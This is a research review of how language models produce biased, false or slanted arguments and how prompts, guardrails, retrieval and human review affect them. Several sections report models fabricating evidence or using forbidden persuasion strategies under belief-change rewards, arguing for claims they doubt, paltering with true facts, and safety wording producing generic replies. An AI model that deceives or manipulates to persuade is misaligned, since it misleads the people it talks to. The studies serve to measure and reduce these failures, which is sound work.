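# Bias and misinformation in arguments written by language models, and what prompts, guardrails and retrieval do about them

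## How language models write arguments and how the results are judged

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on these models. People now use them to argue, for example to answer an opponent in a debate, reply to abuse on social media, or talk someone out of a conspiracy theory. People also use them to find out what to think about a disputed question.

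A counter-argument is a text that argues against a stated claim or the reasons given for it. In *Dynamic Knowledge Integration for Evidence-Driven Counter-Argument Generation with Large Language Models*, Yeginbergen, Oronoz and Agerri (2025) prepared 150 pairs of arguments and counter-arguments from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to dispute it. Counterspeech is a narrower kind of reply that answers a hateful message without aggression, using facts, reasons or another viewpoint. Platforms and campaigners value it because it opposes hate without deleting anything.

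Other studies use whole conversations. For *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) recruited US adults in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and again after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Participants who suspected a plot described it in their own words, and a model then tried over several turns to talk them out of believing it.

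In all these cases someone has told the model which side to take. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), counts only intentional attempts to change a person's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour as persuasion. An everyday chatbot reply usually falls outside that definition. For example, a user may ask whether rent control works when nobody has instructed the model to favour landlords or tenants. The answer may still be biased, and the user's opinion may still change.

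### From prompt to argument

Models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given all the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a complete answer is therefore a product with one factor per token:

P(answer | prompt) = P(a₁ | prompt) × P(a₂ | prompt, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | prompt, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

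Here a₁ to aₙ are the tokens of the answer. The prompt is usually longer than what the user typed. Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that a deployed product assembles it from a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's first message), the conversation so far and any documents the product has looked up. The probabilities come from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in existing text, then adjust the same weights by fine-tuning it on examples of good answers and on human ratings.

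Nothing in this loop checks whether a sentence is true, unless the product adds a step that does. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, use a result from learning theory to explain why models learn fluency more easily than some facts. Grammar and spelling follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, so a model can learn them, but no pattern lets it work out a stranger's birthday. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues proved that a model fresh from next-token training will state falsehoods about such facts at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of them that appear exactly once in its training data. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. Such an error is usually called a hallucination,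 a false or unsupported statement that the model presents as fact without detecting the problem.

Later training reduces the problem, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests hinder a full cure because they reward guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore scores p on average, which is better than the zero for "I don't know" whenever p is above zero. If a wrong answer loses L points, guessing raises the expected score only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of three points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

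The wording of a model's answer is a weak guide to whether it is correct. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with a key detail missing. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% had no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedged answers were wrong more often (64%) than unhedged ones (40%), so a hedge is a reason for some caution, but an answer isn't trustworthy just because it lacks one. The study tested short factual answers, whereas an argument combines many factual statements, each of which could contain the same kind of error.

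A fluent text can also fail to address what it is meant to answer. Yeginbergen and colleagues found that models with no length limit tended to write essays that drifted away from the original argument, so the researchers capped replies at three sentences. In counterspeech, the common fault is a generic reply that only denounces the message as hateful. Models probably write such replies because a denunciation fits almost any hateful message, which makes it a probable continuation.

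A language model's arguments can be one-sided for several reasons. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* mentions two: the model picks up errors and biases from its training data, and fine-tuning on human feedback induces sycophancy, a systematic tendency to agree with the user. A third possible cause is the system prompt, where a company that deploys a chatbot can write its own objective and which the user normally never sees.

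### Four failures, and a text with no false sentence

An invented example helps distinguish the failures. Suppose a resident writes, "The town should close its public library, because everyone reads on screens now." Suppose also that the town's records show that visits have fallen by a fifth in five years, e-book loans have doubled, and one visitor in three comes to use the public computers. A sound reply would be, "One visitor in three comes for the computers, so people who read on screens still need the building." This reply addresses the resident's reason and shows that the conclusion does not follow from it.

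A weak reply would be "Libraries matter, and closing one would be a terrible shame." It is on topic and contains nothing false, but it gives no reason that could persuade anyone who disagrees. An irrelevant reply would be "The town's schools have lost eleven teachers since 2023." This may be true and alarming, but it has no bearing on the library. An inaccurate reply would be "Visits have doubled in five years, so demand is growing." The reasoning is sound, but visits have actually fallen.

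Slant is a systematic tilt towards one side in content, tone, effort or willingness to argue, so it is harder to show in a single reply. Suppose a user asks for the case for keeping the library and gets four energetic paragraphs, then asks for the case for closing it and gets two hedged sentences with a reminder of what libraries do for children. Either reply might seem acceptable on its own. Because the slant shows only when the two are compared, a test for it needs matched requests on both sides.

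Another possible reply is "E-book loans have doubled in five years, and more people came in last March than in the March before." If the March figure is also correct, both statements are true, but a reader will conclude that the library is thriving when it has lost a fifth of its visits. Researchers call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression through selection or missing context. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between local truth, which is the truth of each separate claim, and global truth, which is the truth of the conclusion that the claims support.

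Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, turned this kind of distortion into something measurable. Each of their 160 scenarios supplies six facts about a decision such as buying a financial product, three favourable and three adverse. A model writes one summary under a neutral instruction and another in the role of an institution that wants, for example, more customers. The two summaries are then compared on five points:

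- selection: which of the facts appear;
- emphasis: how much text each side receives;
- ordering: which facts come first;
- specificity: whether the numbers survive;
- framing: whether the wording flatters the benefits or softens the costs, as when a maximum cost of $8,900 becomes "just $8,900".

Across 12 model configurations, the institutional goal mostly changed the order and wording of facts and rarely changed which facts appeared. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the average shift in fact selection was zero, while framing shifted by about 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1. A checker who looked only for missing or false facts would have found almost nothing wrong with those summaries.

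### The yardsticks

The most common way to judge an argument is to have people rate it. *Is Safer Better?* (Bonaldi, Damo and colleagues, 2024) used scales from 1 to 5 for counterspeech. For relevance, a reply scores 5 if it addresses the right topic and target group and picks up a specific detail of the hateful message. It scores 2 if it is so general that it would answer any hateful message. Cogency depends on how many reasons support the reply's claim and whether they are logically sound. A reply scores 5 if it gives several reasons, all sound, 3 if it gives one sound reason, and 1 if it gives no reason that supports its claim. Informativeness depends on how many facts the reply adds to the original message and whether they are correct.

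A reply can score high for informativeness and low for cogency, or the reverse, as two examples in Bonaldi and colleagues' instructions to their raters show. In the first, a hateful post claims that times were better when slavery was legal. The reply says that the Civil War ended slavery in most of the United States, mentions the Confiscation Acts and the Emancipation Proclamation, and dates the ratification of the Thirteenth Amendment to December 6, 1865. It scores 5 for informativeness and 1 for cogency. Everything in it is correct, but none of it is a reason against the post, whose writer already knows that slavery ended and regrets it. In the second example, a post describes cycling, golf and proper English as white activities, and the reply gives several sound reasons against this without citing any outside facts. That reply scores 5 for cogency and 1 for informativeness.

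Studies use different names for scales that combine the number of facts in a reply with their correctness. On Bonaldi and colleagues' informativeness scale, a reply with one slightly wrong fact scores 2, while a reply with no new facts scores 1. The human evaluation in *Beating Hateful Narratives on Social Media with Facts* (2025) included a 1-to-3 scale of this kind named "factuality". A low score on such a scale may mean that the reply contains falsehoods, or only that it contains few facts.

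Raters also disagree with each other. Agreement is usually measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. When two of Bonaldi and colleagues' raters scored the same replies, kappa was between 0.2 and 0.46, depending on the rating scale. Small differences between average ratings are therefore weak evidence unless the sample is large.

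Arguments can also be judged by how much they change people's beliefs. Participants rate their belief in a claim from 0 to 100 before and after reading a text or holding a conversation. The persuasive effect is the average change, ideally after subtracting the change in a control group. Costello, Rabb and colleagues used two control groups, one that chatted with a model about an unrelated subject and one that read a fixed list of the known facts. In the experiment on the Trump shooting, the debunking conversation lowered belief by 7.0 points more than the unrelated chat and by 5.6 points more than the list. The comparison with the list is more informative because it suggests that most of the effect came from something in the conversation that a plain list of facts lacked.

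Many studies use easier measures, such as how persuasive readers think a text is. Neither kind of measure shows whether the text was true. In one experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues removed a model's safeguards and had it argue either for or against conspiracy theories. Participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger on average than those against them (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5), although fact-checking showed that the claims made for the theories were less accurate.

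For that fact-checking, a second model with live web search scored each factual statement from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), and the researchers counted statements scoring below 40 as false. A conversation contained about 35 claims on average, but only 12 or 13 were concrete, checkable and relevant to the belief under discussion. Claim accuracy, the share of checkable statements that a fact-checker rates as true, therefore depends on which statements count as checkable. It also doesn't detect paltering, so the reply about e-books and March visitors would score close to 100.

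Human rating is slow, and distressing when it involves hate speech, so researchers increasingly use language models to score texts instead. Yeginbergen and colleagues found that these model judges matched human opinion better than older automatic measures, which mostly count the words or phrases a text shares with a reference answer. Those measures are easy to beat, since two good replies to the same claim may share few words.

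*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, 2026) compared the judgments of 12 open-weight models with expert ratings of human-written counterspeech. The best agreement with the experts was a kappa of 0.19 when the models scored replies one at a time, and 0.25 when they picked the better of two replies. On the paired choices, two of the models reached a kappa of 0.76 with each other, but neither exceeded 0.21 with the experts. Agreement among model judges is thus poor evidence that they are right, since they may make the same mistakes. All 12 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but a study that relies on a model judge still needs to check it against people on the same task.

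### The remedies and where they act

A prompt constraint is an instruction that limits what the model may write. It can cap the length, specify which part of a message to attack or restrict the sources. Bonaldi and colleagues, for instance, asked for counterspeech of at most two sentences, focused on one quoted part of the hateful message. A truth instruction is a prompt constraint that tells the model to use only accurate claims, even while persuading. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told the model to "always use accurate and truthful arguments". Such instructions change the text from which the model computes its probabilities, without changing its weights. A truth instruction can work only as far as the model can already tell true claims from false ones.

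Guardrails are measures meant to stop harmful output. The term covers three mechanisms, and a finding about one may not hold for the others. Safety training changes the model's weights. Lin stresses that it is not a detachable layer on top of a neutral model, because those weights also hold the model's knowledge and skills. Safety wording is text in the system prompt. For example, Bonaldi and colleagues tested whether guardrails weaken counterspeech by using a line that tells the model to assist "with care, respect, and truth". Filters are separate software that screens the text going into or coming out of the model.

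Retrieval grounding, or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), gives the model evidence. A search system finds documents related to the question, and the model writes its answer with those documents in the prompt. Yeginbergen and colleagues adapted the search step to argument. Their system wrote five queries that challenged a claim's main points, ran them as web searches, and put the results, about 5,500 words on average, in the prompt. For the library, one query might be whether visits to the building have really fallen.

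Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, write the two steps as a product of probabilities:

P(answer | question) = P(documents | question) × P(answer | question, documents)

This product covers only one set of documents, and the full probability is the sum of the products for every set the search might return. The product still shows how errors combine. If the search finds the town's visitor records 80% of the time, and the model reports them correctly in 90% of those cases, the model gives a correct answer from them 72% of the time.

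The first factor covers the search, which can miss the visitor records altogether or return an outdated report, a page about another town's library, a false claim from a blog, or six campaign leaflets from one side. In the last two cases, a model can reproduce its documents perfectly and still give an inaccurate or slanted answer. The second factor covers the writing and is a product over tokens like the one above, with the documents added to the prompt. The model may fail to use the records, misstate them, or add a figure that appears nowhere in them. Hu and colleagues call a conflict with the supplied text a faithfulness error and a conflict with the real world a factuality error. An answer free of both errors can still mislead, for example if the model has the complete records in its prompt but writes only about e-books and last March.

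## The main views of what goes wrong and what would cure it

Researchers tend to attribute weak, false or misleading machine-written arguments to one of four causes: the instructions, the training objective, a lack of evidence, or no person checking the result. Each explanation suggests a different remedy.

### The instructions

The most hopeful view is that models mislead mainly because somebody asks or allows them to. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues reached this view through their experiments on conspiracy theories. They argue that chatbots persuade largely by supplying many relevant facts, which people cannot check during a conversation, so an invented fact can work as well as a real one. Any advantage for truth therefore has to come from the model rather than the reader.

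When the researchers instructed the model to be truthful, its claims became more accurate. The model must therefore already have been able to tell likely truths from likely falsehoods, at least well enough to change what it wrote.

The truth instruction also hampers someone arguing for a false theory more than someone arguing against it, because much of the best material for the theory is made up, while there is plenty of accurate material against it. In some conversations under this instruction, the model began to lay out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote.

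Costello and colleagues offer the instruction as a proof of concept, since a determined propagandist could leave it out of the prompt. They place more hope in developers building the same behaviour into the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories, even when the prompt allowed it to invent evidence. Its competitors mostly complied, so the researchers conclude that developers have to design for this deliberately.

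A model's ability to recognize a false claim doesn't by itself keep that claim out of its arguments. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) reports that models can argue convincingly for a misleading claim even when their stated confidence in it is low. This is compatible with the instructions view, since a good instruction could correct a model that already recognizes the falsehood. But the instruction would have to outweigh whatever else leads the model to deceive.

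### The objective

On the second view, that push comes from training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a scoring rule rates them, and the training process adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, examined what happens when the score is the change in a listener's belief:

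J = μ_T − μ_0

Here μ_0 is the listener's belief before the conversation and μ_T the belief after the last turn, both between 0 and 1. A developer should want a high J from conversations in which the model also uses acceptable methods. Wei and colleagues express this as a second condition, L ≥ L_0, where L scores how acceptable the model's methods are and L_0 is the lowest acceptable score. Training on J alone omits this condition.

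Suppose a reader's belief that the building should stay open rises from 0.4 to 0.5 after either of two replies in the library dispute. One reply cites the visitors who come for the computers, and the other cites a survey that never took place. Both earn a reward of 0.1, so training makes both kinds of reply more probable. Invented surveys are also easier to produce, because a model can write one on any subject without evidence.

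A training objective based only on belief does not necessarily favour dishonesty. Wei and colleagues found that honest methods, including logical appeals, were also associated with larger changes in belief. They argue that with such an objective, training can settle on whichever effective method is easiest to discover.

This would explain why good instructions can wear off. A prompt that lists acceptable and unacceptable strategies improves the model's behaviour at the start, but training then rewards every departure from the list that works. Wei and colleagues saw the benefit fade in this way. In some cases the model's written reasoning correctly named the forbidden strategies, and its argument used them anyway. They therefore changed the score itself. Leaving out a small term for correct formatting, the new rule was:

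reward = μ_T − μ_0 − λ × (number of different unacceptable strategies used)

If λ is 0.3, the honest reply about the library still scores 0.1, while the reply with the invented survey scores −0.2. The rule depends on a model judge that can recognise the unacceptable strategies, and the models trained under it gained less persuasive power.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, apply the same reasoning to markets. They trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users, and misleading content usually increased although they had instructed the models to stay truthful. A company or campaign gains from persuasive text while the public suffers most of the harm from deception, so El and Zou call for governance and better incentives as well as technical safeguards. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) suggests that the problem can also arise in ordinary chatbots that no one trained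 specifically to persuade. After training on human feedback, models more often made claims that had little support from their internal estimates.

A milder version of this view is that models can produce falsehoods even when nobody rewards falsehood. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, found that models persuaded people most when they packed a conversation with factual claims, and that the methods that raised persuasion also tended to lower accuracy. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, a co-author, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). In his account, a bot that needs many facts eventually runs out of good ones and starts "making up claims", as he told Scientific American.

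On this account, falsehoods are a by-product of the demand for quantity. Hackenburg and colleagues say that most of their results would fit equally well if false claims helped cause persuasion, but they lean towards the by-product reading because telling a model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive. Wei and colleagues, by contrast, found that fabrication was among the strategies most closely associated with changes in belief, but this was only a correlation, and the listener was another language model.

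The remedy depends on which view is right. Asking for fewer claims or supplying better facts might be enough if falsehoods are a by-product, but a developer has to penalise them if they persuade in their own right. Some of the loss of accuracy that Hackenburg and colleagues measured came from a prompt that asked for facts and evidence, with no new training. Pressure to persuade can therefore come from the prompt too, and a change in training would not remove all of it.

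### The evidence

A model can be truthful and still argue badly. "Libraries matter" would satisfy any instruction to be truthful, but it includes no particular fact about this library, such as how many people come for the computers. Neither a stricter instruction nor a better objective can supply that fact. On the third view, this lack of facts explains both vagueness and error, because a model without the particulars has to stay general or make something up.

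*Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation* (Martone, Bonaldi and Guerini, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which Lisker and colleagues asked models for "fact-based" replies to conspiracy theories without giving them any documents. The replies were generic and often contained made-up information.

Researchers were supplying documents to argument generators before today's chatbots existed. In 2018 Hua and Wang built a generator that retrieved evidence from Wikipedia. Others searched Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, or added news articles. Yeginbergen and colleagues argue that such fixed collections suit argument poorly. An encyclopedia holds mostly settled facts, while a dispute may depend on last month's events or on what the people involved have observed. A collection assembled in advance also contains nothing newer than its last update,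 so their system searches the live web.

The kind of document matters as well. When a hateful message is built around a false story, a reply that corrects only the story leaves the stereotype behind it unchallenged. For such messages, Martone and colleagues supplied both fact-checking articles, which deal with the story, and reports from campaigning organisations, which deal with the stereotype.

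Yeginbergen and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They removed philosophical and deeply subjective topics from their data because evidence can settle little about them. Models didn't always use the evidence in their prompts, and on sensitive subjects such as religion or politics they tended to fall back on generalities. Human judges sometimes preferred those generalities to replies built on facts. Supplying good documents therefore solves only part of the problem.

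### Human review

Many counterspeech researchers doubt that any technical measure is good enough to let a machine post replies unsupervised. One reason is that retrieved documents can be wrong or one-sided. Another is paltering, or misleading people with true statements, which Costello and colleagues name as a limit of their truth instruction. To catch paltering, someone has to ask what the text leaves out and what a reader will conclude from it.

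Research on counterspeech, or replies to online hate, has recommended human involvement since at least 2020. *Generating Counter Narratives against Online Hate Speech* (2020) proposed that a model write drafts, crowd-workers or a classifier filter them, and experts correct the rest, because the technology was not yet mature and its replies were repetitive. *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (2023) compared counterspeech generators with machine translation and email-writing tools, and recommended using the generators only to make suggestions, since plausible text may not be factual. *DisCGen* (2023) added that an insensitive reply can itself hurt people, and said such systems are meant to relieve moderators rather than replace them.

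Martone and colleagues provide some of the best support for this view, because they concluded that human revision was necessary even though their model's prompt already included expert guidelines and relevant documents. The experts added missing context, split up long sentences and cut stock phrases such as "it's important to recognize". They also left many replies unchanged, so the finding supports checking every reply more than rewriting every one.

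Arguments of this kind would lose force as models improved, but Schmidt and Koch (2026), in *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech*, give a reason for involving a person that would hold even if models never made mistakes. They regard a counterspeech comment as a public moral act, for which the person who posts it should take responsibility and in which that person's own voice should be heard. Their browser tool requires users to enter their own ideas before it offers three drafts, and users choose, edit and post the comment themselves.

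Review takes time. Schmidt and Koch's participants took longer with the tool than without it, and Martone and colleagues' experts spent several minutes on each reply. A campaign that posts a limited number of replies has time for this. A chatbot that answers strangers in real time has no editor, so readers have to check its answers themselves, which Costello and colleagues say they cannot do during the conversation.

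### The complaint about guardrails

Bonaldi and colleagues raise an objection that affects all four views. They argue that safety wording in the prompt does harm even in counterspeech, a task that already aims at civility. In their experiment, the wording led the model to fill its short replies with denunciations and appeals to strive for a better society, which left less room for reasons. Without the wording, the replies were more direct and better argued, and raters found them about as suitable in tone. Bonaldi and colleagues want developers to keep guardrails but balance helpfulness and harmlessness better. They suspect that training on human feedback may build the same weakness into a model's weights, where changing the prompt would not remove it.

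Their safety instruction also asked for truth, so the result doesn't show which of its demands weakened the arguments. Costello and colleagues tested an instruction that asked for both accuracy and successful persuasion, and their model remained persuasive against conspiracy theories. An instruction to be accurate may therefore weaken an honest argument less than an instruction to be nice.

People who favour other remedies make similar complaints. Yeginbergen and colleagues blame safety guardrails for generic replies on topics that lack a factual basis. Some of Schmidt and Koch's participants wanted to express legitimate anger or plain disagreement, but the tool steered them towards empathy. Its prompt ranked the safeguards above the user's own contribution, so involving the user did not fully avoid the problem.

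### Where the views agree and where they part

The remedies act at different points, and researchers often combine them. Wei and colleagues got their best results by adding prompt guidance and examples of honest persuasion to the penalty. Martone and colleagues combined guidelines, documents and experts. Rand is an author of both the paper that tested the truth instruction and the one that found a trade-off between persuasion and accuracy.

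Some of the disagreement may also come from studying different models. Costello and colleagues gave a truth instruction to a commercial model without training it further, while Wei and colleagues trained small models to change beliefs. Such an instruction could work on the commercial model but fail on the small trained ones.

Several factual questions remain in dispute:

- **How far do machine-written arguments still fall short of expert ones?** If the shortfall is mostly one of facts, documents should close it. If it is one of judgement or voice, they will not.
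- **Can a model recognise a false claim while it is arguing?** Costello and colleagues infer that it can, at least well enough to follow a truth instruction. Wei and colleagues found that models sometimes accepted their own fabrications as genuine evidence, especially when questioned in the role of persuader. Training them to spot fabrications did little to make their arguments more honest.
- **Do false claims persuade people, or do they only accompany a demand for more facts?**
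- **Does a truth instruction hold under pressure?** The pressure may come from training, or from a company whose system prompt also asks for sales.
- **Do retrieved documents improve an argument in practice?**
- **How much can a text mislead when every statement in it is true, and who notices?** The case for human review assumes that people catch what automatic checks miss, which is itself open to testing.
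- **Do guardrails weaken arguments in general?** Bonaldi and colleagues tested one safety line on one small model.
- **Does slant have the same causes as falsehood?** A truth instruction leaves a model free to argue one side with more energy than the other, so a remedy for false claims need not correct a tilt.

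## Whether machine-written arguments are weaker than those of human experts

Models from 2023 and 2024 often wrote weaker replies than capable people. In text conversations, recent models change people's opinions more than champion debaters and professional canvassers do. Much of the apparent conflict between studies arises because they compare different models with different people and measure success differently.

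### Where models fell short

In *"Reasoning" with Rhetoric*, Verma, Jaidka and Churina (2025) built Counterfire, a collection of about 38,000 machine-written counter-arguments, by having models rewrite replies from r/ChangeMyView in particular styles. These styles include justification, which relies on cited evidence, and reciprocity, which engages with the person who wrote the post. Much of the work used GPT-3.5 and models of similar age, though the published version adds newer ones such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1.

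Readers preferred the models' styled replies to the plain ones, but they liked human replies best. In a comparison covering 2,000 posts, crowd workers ranked the replies (lower is better). Human replies averaged 2.24 in the reciprocity style, compared with 2.93 for GPT-3.5, and 2.19 in the justification style, compared with 2.56. The human writers made fewer but more specific claims than the model, and their tone was less polite.

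Verma and colleagues describe a trade-off between evidence and style. GPT-3.5 included fewer specific details when the prompt asked for a particular style. They suspect that when the prompt stressed evidence, the model wrote an essay that no longer engaged with the other person.

The human writers in Counterfire were Reddit users, not experts. Their replies are also an uneven standard for comparison, since human reference texts from the same forum ranked low in Yeginbergen and colleagues' experiment.

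Research on counterspeech found a different weakness. Mun, Vianna and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Denouncing Hate*, defined six ways to answer a stereotype, such as giving a counterexample, explaining where the stereotype came from, or simply denouncing it. For each of ten stereotypes, they wrote one reply of each kind and asked crowd workers which were most convincing. Workers picked denunciation as their first choice least often.

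The researchers compared GPT-4's replies with ChangeMyView comments that had changed the original poster's mind. GPT-4 denounced in 55.6% of its replies, compared with 32.6% of the human comments. It gave counterexamples less often, in 31.5% of its replies compared with 43.6% of the human comments.

The evidence that GPT-4's replies use fewer counterexamples is stronger than the evidence that they use more denunciation. Mun and colleagues used GPT-4 to label the strategies and checked its labels against their own with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. GPT-4 scored 0.73 for counterexamples, compared with 0.42 for always answering "no". It scored 0.46 for denunciation, barely above the 0.44 for always answering "no". GPT-4's replies combined about four of the six strategies on average, slightly more than the human comments. Its denunciations therefore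 usually came with reasons, even if those reasons were less specific.

*Assessing the Human Likeness of AI-Generated Counterspeech* (2024) similarly reports that models given only a prompt wrote long replies full of stock invitations to constructive conversation, which ignored what the hateful post had said. Replies by ordinary users were more specific and sometimes ruder. Models fine-tuned for the task came closer to the human replies in specificity, so the generic tone was not inherent to language models.

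Arguments rated higher for quality do not necessarily win readers over. *AI Argues Differently* compared counter-arguments by people and three models on ChangeMyView. The models' texts were closer to the textbook ideal of a cogent, justified and respectful argument. They also used a less varied vocabulary and stayed closer to the style of the post they answered. Readers of Counterfire, by contrast, favoured blunter and more specific replies.

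### GPT-4 against consultants and online opponents

An early test found no general gap in persuasiveness between GPT-4 and professionals. For *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) recruited eight US political consultants with experience in messaging strategy. They gave the consultants and GPT-4 the same request for a message of under 200 words, for or against a position on vaccine mandates, election rigging or deportations. In a preregistered experiment, 4,955 Americans read either a set of these messages or nothing, then rated their agreement with each position.

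GPT-4 and the consultants were about equally persuasive when writing messages associated with the political left. GPT-4's right-leaning messages were more persuasive than the consultants' by 3.4 to 6.3 points out of 100, although the smallest difference was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. All eight consultants were Democrats, so they may have been worse at arguing against their own beliefs. Their right-leaning messages were as long as their left-leaning ones, so message length gives no sign that they tried less hard.

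The consultants may also have been unused to the format. Professionals more often write slogans, speeches or debate rebuttals, and they may spend weeks on a message with colleagues. Each position had only three expert messages, so a few weak texts could have affected the result. The comparison on left-leaning messages is therefore fairer, and in it GPT-4 matched the experts at a short written task.

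Live debate gave a similar result. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had people debate either GPT-4 or another person online. According to Noels and colleagues, GPT-4 was about as persuasive as the human opponents, and significantly more persuasive when given a little personal information about its opponent. The human opponents were crowd workers, so the experiment is weak evidence about how GPT-4 compares with experts.

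Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, combined Salvi and colleagues' results with those of six other studies. To put different scales on a common footing, they used Hedges' g:

g = c × (M_model − M_human) / SD

Here M_model and M_human are the average outcomes after a model's and a person's arguments, SD is the pooled standard deviation, and c is a small correction for limited sample size. Across 17,422 participants, g was 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero.

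The results behind that average vary considerably, and about 76% of the variation came from real differences between studies rather than chance. The model, the subject and the choice between a single message and a conversation together accounted for most of those differences, but this explanation is tentative because it was fitted to only 12 results. Five of the 12 concern GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the search for studies ended in May 2025. The meta-analysis is best read as a summary of how early models compared with mostly non-expert writers.

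### Recent models against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding comparison so far. In four preregistered experiments, people chatted by text with either a model or a human persuader. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three of the experiments measured how much the conversations, which typically lasted 14 minutes, changed people's positions on UK policy.

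The human persuaders were much stronger than those in earlier work. One group was the top performers from a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They helped choose the issues, researched them for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

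| Human persuaders | Number | Their persuasive effect | The models' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament's top performers | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The effects in the table are relative to a control group that chatted with a model about a non-political subject. The expert debaters had almost twice the effect of random workers. But when Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect for each debater and online worker separately, no one's effect exceeded the models' average.

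Coaching did little to make the debaters more persuasive. Forty-three of them came back for two four-hour sessions, in which they practised against the model that had beaten them and looked up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. The models' effect was still 4.1 points larger.

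The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held a model to roughly human length and speed, its lead in persuasiveness over the coached debaters fell to zero, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

The likely reason is the number of claims. An unrestricted model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and a restricted one made about 12. Across the human and machine groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The accuracy of those claims varied widely between models. The researchers limited length and speed together, so it is unclear which mattered more.

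Models were also better than canvassers at raising money. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence over the control group, while a conversation with a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable level. After about four and a half months, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations.

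The experiments did not test some kinds of expertise. All the conversations were in text between strangers, and human persuaders could not paste prepared answers into the chat platform or type while waiting for a reply. A speaker in the same room, or one the listener already trusts, might do better.

### Different ways of winning

An argument can impress readers without winning a debate. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) staged 192 debates on British politics between 13 computer science students and nine systems built on GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium. They ranked the contestants twice, by readers' judgements of short excerpts and by who won under the debate's formal rules.

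Both rankings used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each contestant i a strength θᵢ:

P(i beats j) = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ))

Two equally strong contestants each win half the time. The calculation finds the strengths that best fit all the observed wins and losses.

The nine systems took the first nine places in the readers' ranking. In the formal ranking, students held five of the top ten places, including first. The student who came first had placed 15th with readers. The readers' favourite, a version of GPT-4o with retrieved material and several cooperating agents, came 13th in the formal ranking.

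This doesn't quite show that the models reasoned worse. A contestant lost by conceding the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing its own, and each model judged for itself whether it had done so. A model that concedes too easily would lose even with sound arguments. The researchers also ran no significance tests, and a few results can change a ranking of 22 contestants. Still, the difference between the two rankings is a reason not to treat readers' approval as proof of good reasoning.

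How readers rate the models' arguments also depends on which people the models are compared with. In Robinson and colleagues' study, readers preferred the models' arguments to those of students, who had to argue an assigned side within a time limit. In Counterfire, readers preferred replies by Reddit users, who had chosen their own subjects and could take their time.

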